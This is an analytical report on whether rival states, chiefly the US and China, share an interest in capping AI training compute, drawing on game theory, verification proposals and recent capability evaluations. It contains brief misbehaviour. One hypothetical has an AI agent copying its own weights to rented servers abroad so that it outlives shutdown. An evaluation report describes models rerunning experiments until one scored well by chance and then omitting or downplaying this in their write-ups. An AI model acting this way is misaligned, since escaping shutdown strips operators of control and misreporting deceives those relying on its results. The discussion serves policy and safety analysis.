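# Which Dangerous AI Capability Gives Rival States a Shared Interest in Capping AI Training

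## Training caps and the dangers they could target

A training cap is an agreed limit on how much computation may be used to train any one AI model. Researchers have drafted several international agreements around such a limit, but none is in force. None could work without the United States and China, where nearly all of the most capable models come from. The two states are rivals, and each expects to gain from better AI, so they would accept a cap only to hold off something that each fears more than it wants those gains.

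Four dangers recur in the debate over training caps: AI that helps terrorists make weapons, AI systems that escape their operators' control, AI that does AI research, and superintelligence. A government may share its rival's fear of one of these and still think that a cap on training is the wrong response.

### What a cap would limit

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. To train it, developers show the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.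 Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and usually needs less computing and more human labour. Running the finished model is called inference and is separate from training.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic arithmetic step by a computer. (FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second.) The total equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer manages to use, and the running time. For example, ten thousand chips at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent efficiency. A group with a hundred such chips would need about 27 years for the same run.

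A large part of the case for a cap is that frontier training needs things that are hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that AI chips are expensive and specialised, and that a frontier developer needs thousands of them. A handful of factories make virtually all of the best ones. In its running estimates, *Trends in AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold a year. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes.

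Inspectors would find a capability harder to verify than compute, because they would have to test for it, and tests find only what the testers thought to look for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute as the trigger for this reason, and because a limit on compute takes effect before the dangerous model exists.

Timing matters because a model is much easier to run and copy than to train. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as did Scher and colleagues when they wrote their draft. MIRI wants superintelligence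 stopped, but the point about copying holds regardless of that aim.

### Why compute is only a rough guide

A training cap weakens over time because developers need less and less compute to reach the same ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reproduces an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. The estimates that Barnett collects range from 3 to 60. In two years, a developer could reach today's abilities with a ninth of the compute at the low end of his range, or a 3,600th at the high end, where an unrevised cap would by then restrain very little.

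Two models show how loosely training compute can track capability. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, used roughly 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over one per cent as much. On Epoch's index of general capability, the two score 147 and 148. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used more than eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

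Besides better algorithms, developers have other ways to improve models that a cap counting only the first big training run would mostly miss. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and some have got strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can't advance the frontier, but it does spread abilities that frontier models already have. Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which raises its ability without further training. Fine-tuning, the adjustment of a finished model for a new purpose, typically takes less than one per cent of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

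Supporters of caps know this. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would also need limits on AI research itself, a much bigger demand on a government than counting its chips. Without either a falling limit or restrictions on research, a training cap mostly just delays the dangers it targets.

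### Who trains the most capable models

By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and always by at least four. The gap looks smaller in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that an American proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only public models, and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

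How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers set Moonshot's Kimi K3 to attack a simulated company network in July 2026. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

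Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. But China has many more companies developing AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies at the frontier, compared with a changing group of dozens in China.

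### Four dangers

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person or group gains from using an AI model. The concern here is uplift to non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal gangs or individuals acting without a government. For example, four people with some undergraduate biology could download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards, and repeatedly ask it why their attempts to grow a pathogen failed. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

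Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, a company might let an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, manage its servers. The agent could then copy its weights to rented machines in another country and keep running there after the company shuts down the original.

In automated AI research, AI systems design and train better AI systems. Thousands of copies of one model might propose experiments, run them overnight and write the training code for their successor, while a few dozen people try to keep up with summaries of the work. Scher and colleagues think this process could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

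Superintelligence, the last of the four, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government that controlled such a system could get better war plans from it than from its entire general staff, and perhaps new weapons that its rivals could not counter. But Scher and colleagues expect a superintelligence built with present methods to end up outside human control, and plausibly to cause human extinction.

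The four dangers overlap. Automated research is dangerous mainly because it could bring on the others sooner. Loss of control would be worst with a superintelligence, but a much less capable agent could still escape its operators' control. Terrorist uplift is somewhat separate, since it takes only a competent model and a malicious user. Barnett groups nearly all of this under "catastrophically dangerous" systems, meaning models that could do the damage directly, models that could help build such models, and models that someone could modify into either. That grouping suits his purpose of keeping the option of restraint open. It is less useful for working out what rivals might agree on, because a superintelligence that nobody controls threatens everyone, while one controlled by Washington or Beijing mainly threatens its rival.

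### What the choice of danger settles

How low a training cap has to be depends partly on the danger it is meant to prevent. Someone who feared only superintelligence, and thought it would take far larger runs than today's, could set the cap near the largest publicly known run and leave every current product legal. A model may need much less training than that to help terrorists with pathogens, so a cap meant to prevent such help would probably rule out some models already on sale. In practice, the choice of danger doesn't settle the cap, because nobody knows how much training any of these dangers requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) shows that the strict caps in published proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, even though their main fear is superintelligence, because they want to be cautious given this uncertainty.

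The capability level at which models become dangerous also affects which countries must sign. If only the most advanced models are dangerous, the United States and China could cover most of the danger for a while. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. If the danger comes from moderately capable models that anyone can download, every country with a competent laboratory matters from the start.

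What inspectors must verify would also depend on the danger the cap targets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, distinguish between locating the chips, showing that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirming that test results come from the model in question. A simple cap needs the first two. A cap against terrorist uplift would also need the third, because that danger depends on what a released model can do. A cap against automated research would be even harder to verify. A model good enough to automate research could speed up progress just by running, as Barnett notes, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing even when nobody was training a model.

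Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to foreign inspectors. China has less computing power to give up, but it would also lose the chance to overtake the United States. If the cap targets superintelligence, both countries would give up the hope of dominating the other, and a government confident of winning might value that hope more than anything else it would lose.

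### Four questions for each danger

An engineered pandemic would hurt every party because it would cross borders, and a runaway agent might too. Whether superintelligence seems dangerous to every party depends on whether one believes its owner could control it, and two governments could read the same evidence differently.

A second question is whether the capability helps the state that has it, because a state may badly want a capability even if it endangers everyone. States with their own weapons laboratories gain little from a chatbot that coaches amateurs in making pathogens, though the same knowledge of biology has medical uses. Automated research is close to the opposite case. Barnett expects the incentive to build it to be especially strong, partly because its danger is less obvious than that of a system that could do direct harm.

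The third question is whether a training cap would prevent the danger better than a less burdensome measure, since states that share a fear may not share an interest in a cap. To guard against terrorists, governments might check who orders synthetic DNA, or stop developers from publishing the weights of certain models, without limiting the size of training runs. For superintelligence, the alternatives include licensing, a joint international project, and racing ahead while slowing the other side down. Scher and colleagues reject all of these, but a government that trusted its own engineers might accept at least one.

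Finally, the parties would need to be able to recognise a breach. A FLOP limit might be easy to check if training took place in one huge data centre, but a state that meant to cheat would more likely spread the run across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might therefore have to watch even fairly small data centres. Most of the verification methods they survey still needed years of development when they wrote. Even with better inspection, a state could stay under the cap and reach the dangerous capability through better algorithms, or exceed the cap to train a model that harms nobody.

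## Game models of when mutual restraint pays

A state tempted to cheat on a training cap has to weigh what it would gain against the danger it would create, and both depend on what its rival does. Game theory is the mathematics of such interdependent choices. A game with two states and two options is enough to show when a shared danger gives rivals a reason to hold back.

### A game between two states

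Each state either keeps to the cap or races. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of 0. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth G, and its rival loses L by falling behind. If both race, neither gains G or loses L. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which each state loses C no matter who caused it. The probability of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do, with q at least as large as p.

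A chance p of losing C costs pC on average. The game looks the same from either side, so one state's payoffs are enough to describe it:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −L − pC |
| State races | G − pC | −qC |

If a state expects its rival to hold back, it gets 0 by doing the same and G − pC by racing, so restraint is its best reply when pC > G. If it expects its rival to race, it gets −qC by racing too and −L − pC by holding back, so racing is its best reply when L > (q − p)C. Only the difference between q and p matters in the second case, because the rival has already created the risk p and holding back avoids only the extra risk from a second racer.

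### Three illustrative cases

Let C be 1,000 and G and L each be 100, so that catastrophe is ten times as bad as falling behind. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

| Probabilities | Lone racer gets | State left behind gets | Each gets if both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, q = 0.03 | 80 | −120 | −30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
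| p = 0.3, q = 0.35 | −200 | −400 | −350 | Assurance game |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.5 | −200 | −400 | −500 | Restraint always best |

With p at 0.02 and q at 0.03, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A state that races gets 80 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and loses 30 instead of 120 if its rival races. Both therefore race and end up at −30, when mutual restraint would have left each at 0.

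Raising p to 0.3 and q to 0.35 changes the best reply to restraint. A state that races alone now loses 200 on average, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because it loses 350 by racing and 400 by holding back. The game is now an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone.

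If q is 0.5 instead, the second racer adds so much danger that a state would rather be left behind and lose 400 than race and lose 500. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does, so trust hardly matters.

### What governments have to believe

Nobody knows p, so governments have to act on their own estimates of it. The condition pC > G is equivalent to p > G/C, and in the examples G/C is 0.1, or 10 per cent. Two rivals share an interest in self-sustaining restraint only if both believe p is above that level. A government that puts p at 5 per cent may worry about catastrophe and still want to race.

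Each state also needs some confidence that the other will hold back. In the assurance game above, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival will. The threshold is low because racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint. It rises to about 71 per cent when p is 0.12 and q is 0.17, so a government that is only just convinced of the danger needs to be much surer of its rival.

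One sceptical government can prevent mutual restraint. If it puts p at 0.02, it will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts p at 0.3 and q at 0.35 will then race as well. Even if neither government is a sceptic and both put p at 0.3, they could still race if each thought it more than 80 per cent likely that the other was one. Public statements of alarm might help, but a government that wanted its rival to slow down would have a reason to exaggerate its fears.

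Inspection could make an agreement possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first case above, suppose that both sides return to the mutual race if inspectors catch a cheat in time. Cheating then brings 80 if it succeeds and −30 if it fails, so it is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 73 per cent. But each state gains only 30 from avoiding the race, so the burden of inspection on either state can't exceed that. In the assurance game, each would gain 350 from avoiding the race and could accept a much greater burden, though inspection would serve mainly to reassure them.

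### Whether a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier

The closest published counterpart to this game is *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety, and exactly one gets there first. If only one accelerates, its chance of being first rises above 50 per cent. The gain from accelerating is that rise multiplied by how much more being first is worth than being second. For example, if the chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent and being first is worth 500 more, the gain is 0.3 × 500 = 150. When the gain exceeds the shared harm from risky development, the game is a prisoner's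 dilemma. When the harm is larger, it is an assurance game, which the paper calls a coordination game.

Restraint in the RAND model means building AGI more carefully, which is less demanding than a cap that stops development at some level. The model also assumes the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the notation used here, q equals p, so restraint can never be the best reply to a country that accelerates.

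Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a bleaker conclusion from a similar assumption. Once a rival is racing, a state faces the same shared catastrophe whether it races or waits, so the catastrophe cancels out of its decision. In the game above, if q = p, the condition for racing, L > (q − p)C, reduces to L > 0, however large C is. Tan calls the resulting conditions a "suicide region", where rational states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. He also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they leave the winner's prize intact.

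Tan attributes the difference from the RAND result to timing. Abraham and colleagues let countries choose before a race begins, while in his model it is already under way. But the two results largely agree, since mutual racing is stable in the RAND model too. Tan's stronger claim, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, depends on a second racer adding no danger. If two projects each had an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 51 per cent, and with C at 1,000 a state would do better to stay out. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so perhaps only one system could ever fail, though a close race might still make the winner more careless.

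In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing, or keeping roughly level with safety research, is the only stable outcome when it is high. In between, either can happen, as in the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh built the model for firms but think it may also apply to the United States and China. Their result supports the common intuition that greater danger favours restraint, provided each side can see and respond to what the other does. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before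 its rival responds.

### The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Some writers argue that one of these games must be the right model. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises that they attribute to people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, too sudden for others to match and strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational and well informed, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue from these premises that nobody should want the race.

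The first risk of racing is war. A nuclear power about to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the project responsible, perhaps with sabotage or conventional strikes on data centres. The racing state could avoid an attack if its rival had not noticed the danger, but then there would be no race. It could try to work in secret, but such large facilities are hard to hide. Or its rival might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any margin for safety.

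A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it built. A system able to defeat every other military could also defeat its owner's, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the state kept control, the few people who commanded the system could overpower their government, and the United States might then lose the liberal democracy it had raced to protect.

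Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents states with an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

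The argument is much weaker if leaders think the risk of losing control is small. Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate that risk, but say that a decisive military advantage would make loss of control more likely and more damaging. The same advantage also makes winning more valuable. If the gain from winning (G) and the cost of losing control (C) both double, the threshold G/C doesn't change, and a leader who puts the probability of losing control (p) below it will still race. The argument also depends heavily on the premise that states mainly want survival, because that makes G small. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals for its own sake would stop only at a much higher p.

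Their own numerical example shows how a frightened state can choose to race. The United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control of it, putting human survival at stake. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. Better assurance that China won't build one could reverse the decision, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but only if the United States was racing out of fear.

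Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that the risk of war would persuade a government to accept limits on AI training if it dismissed the risk of losing control. They find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless, though they think an attack more likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Leaders who did so would fear neither a runaway system nor a war to prevent one. The third risk, the concentration of power at home, might appeal to a leader who expected to hold that power.

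### Hostility, leads and information

Earlier models were about how careful competitors would be, and assumed that one of them would finish. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the chance that this ends well equals the safety level it chose. Each team also has a degree of enmity towards the others, from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

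More enmity always raises the danger in this model, and more teams usually do. More information can raise it too. For two teams with full enmity, and with skill varying over the same range as safety, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and 67 per cent if both know both teams' skill. At half that enmity, the figures fall to 0 and 42 per cent. A team that learns its rival's skill is close to its own has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether the risk is worth taking.

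Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but have reason to compete harder when they learn they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. Automated AI research could make a race more decisive by letting a small lead grow quickly.

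These results seem to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's warning about hidden capabilities because the two models make different assumptions. A competitor in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down and see whether its rival follows, while the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot respond to each other. For an agreement, knowing whether the other side is complying matters more than knowing whose AI is better. A limit on training compute therefore has some appeal, since inspectors could confirm that a run stayed below it without learning how capable the AI was.

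Armstrong and colleagues assume that disaster is never worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and skill largely decides the outcome, their formulas imply that a mutual pause between equally matched states is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Mutual racing also remains stable until catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad.

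When one state is ahead, the trailing state is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It would pause if its rival did. The trailing state would pause only if catastrophe were at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. A danger great enough to restrain two equal states might therefore restrain only the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) likewise finds that a highly hostile state may gamble on risky technology when it is close behind. American fear of catastrophe would therefore not be enough to secure a cap on training if China was behind and less afraid.

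### How long a pause could hold

A pause that both sides want at the start can still become too expensive to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower who agree to freeze their AI capabilities and continue safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the model to test Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement. The pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

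The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for absorbing what the leader has discovered. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, but it weakens as the gap closes because less is left to absorb. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops.

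Those 12 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover that the follower is cheating and restart its own programme. The window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply, because they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A secret programme that starts later begins with more computing power but has the same gap to close. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it began a year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it began after two years.

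Inspectors have to search more intensively when the window is shorter. Gan sets the payoffs so that each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. Without inspection, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and both return to the open race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to make cheating no better than complying, even though 68 per cent of attempts to cheat would still succeed.

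Each country gains 1.5 by avoiding the race, so it will spend no more than that on inspection. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 on inspection deters cheating only while the response window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that level 18.9 months into the pause. After two years, adequate inspection would cost 1.8, so both countries would rather race.

Gan considers two main ways to extend the limit. Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors able to confirm it, makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which moves the limit to month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspection moves it to month 31.8. By then, a cheat in a planned 36-month pause would have too little time to catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies. But if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation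 lasts only until month 10.9, and if inspection costs twice as much, the pause can't begin at all.

A training cap alone would not stop the catch-up time from shrinking, because it limits the compute that goes into one model but lets the total stock of chips grow. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time would stop shrinking only if compute stopped growing. That would require limits on building data centres or making chips, a much larger sacrifice than a cap on individual training runs.

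Parity makes a pause harder to maintain. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind initially needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection, which is more than either side will accept at the cost Gan assumes. If the two are also equal in capability, a cheat takes the lead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a decisive lead is equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation can't start.

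China currently falls between Gan's main example and parity. Epoch AI estimates that it has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. Chinese researchers would therefore advance at about 37 per cent of the American speed from the same starting point, on Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. His calculations for closer rivals would then put the limit between 2.5 and 8 months. The comparison is rough because national totals include many chips that no frontier developer uses.

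All of these dates depend on assumed inputs. Gan takes the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe under full-speed development from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A. He says he has no evidence to guide his values for survival and strategic control. The 75 per cent figure affects the extension to 25.5 months, which relies on a simulated reduction in risk, but not the 18.9-month limit, because the agreement game uses its own lower risks: 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In his main example, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the paused leader but still finish second after the leader restarted.

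When Gan replaces the milder risks with those from the full scenario, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart it. The leader's threat to resume racing if the follower cheats is therefore not credible, and no amount of inspection can deter the follower from cheating. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race brings so little benefit that the agreement fails almost at once.

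## Capabilities that promise dominance as well as catastrophe

How much a state gains by racing alone depends on the capability it is pursuing. AI that helps amateurs make pathogens gives a government very little, but other capabilities could put a state ahead of every rival. A government will forgo one of those only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is high, because restraint is worthwhile only when pC exceeds G. Automated AI research might offer the largest gain, though nobody has achieved it yet. AI is already capable of offensive hacking, which offers a smaller gain.

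### How a small lead could grow

AI researchers think of a way to improve a model, write the code, run experiments on a bank of chips, study the results and build whatever worked into the next model. If AI could do every step, each improvement would produce a better researcher, which would find the next improvement sooner. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this an "intelligence recursion" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's work on AI.

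Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. In theory, the copies would equal a million human researchers. But they would have to share chips for their experiments, and some experiments take weeks no matter how fast the researcher thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore consider a much smaller, tenfold overall speed-up, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

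Suppose that one country is six months behind another in AI research, and that full automation makes research ten times faster. In the six months before the follower automates its own research, the leader makes progress that would once have taken five years. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as wide. If automation only doubled the speed of research, the gap would grow to a year of ordinary progress, which a rival might well tolerate.

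A wide enough gap could become a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of dominance. A state might be able to subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked their infrastructure. Or it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly by making those deterrents useless, either by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile shield.

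The speed that makes the loop attractive also makes it hard to control. Each generation of AI would build the next, starting from models whose safeguards are only partly reliable. Developers could not test the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster they wanted to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control. Human checks would help, but at ten times the normal speed, a one-week review would mean giving up ten weeks of ordinary progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that companies have strong incentives to remove people from the process, because the first to automate could gain a decisive advantage. A government that thought its rival was close to that advantage would have the same incentive.

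Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, so the Americans had much less reason to hurry. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent.

### How close automated research is

In October 2026 AI still did poorly at carrying out a whole research project. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to match a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the paper on the technique. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, code them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

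On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But it also slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method improved nothing. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out.

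Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the paper in their training data but still fell short of its result. Owen and Bye infer that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. A single technique is a narrow basis for judging a field, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Even so, a government that had handed its AI research to these models would have gained little and would have needed people to check every result.

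Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

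In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is well short of research without people. The two accounts may be compatible, because AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up overall progress if improvements are also becoming harder to find. The speed-up may also have begun since October.

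If research has not accelerated, a six-month lead stays at six months, and the advantage of automating research first is still hypothetical. DeepMind attributes much of its progress beyond its own trend to more compute, which a training cap would directly limit. But governments may not get a clear signal when research does start to accelerate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

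### Hacking as the nearer prize

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. The test conditions favoured the attacker because the models ran without safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

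An intelligence service could use such a model to read a rival's plans or prepare to disrupt its industry, at a cost that would be a tiny part of a defence budget. A company network is very different from a national power grid, so the result doesn't show that any state could cripple another. But a government would find this capability useful even if it didn't bring dominance, and would lose a real advantage by agreeing to go without it.

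The advantage may not last long. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. If that lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks about as well as GPT-6 Astra by about the middle of 2027. The leading state will then face the same threat as everyone else, which gives it a reason to restrict the publication of weights. It has less reason to limit its own training, because training keeps it six months ahead.

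The US government already seems to treat some of these abilities as strategic. In early December, the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg. The agency also wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings.

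The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The request to slow down may have been ordinary caution about a danger to everybody, but the requested pause would have kept the knowledge in American hands. Chinese officials could reasonably take the request as a sign of how much Washington values the findings.

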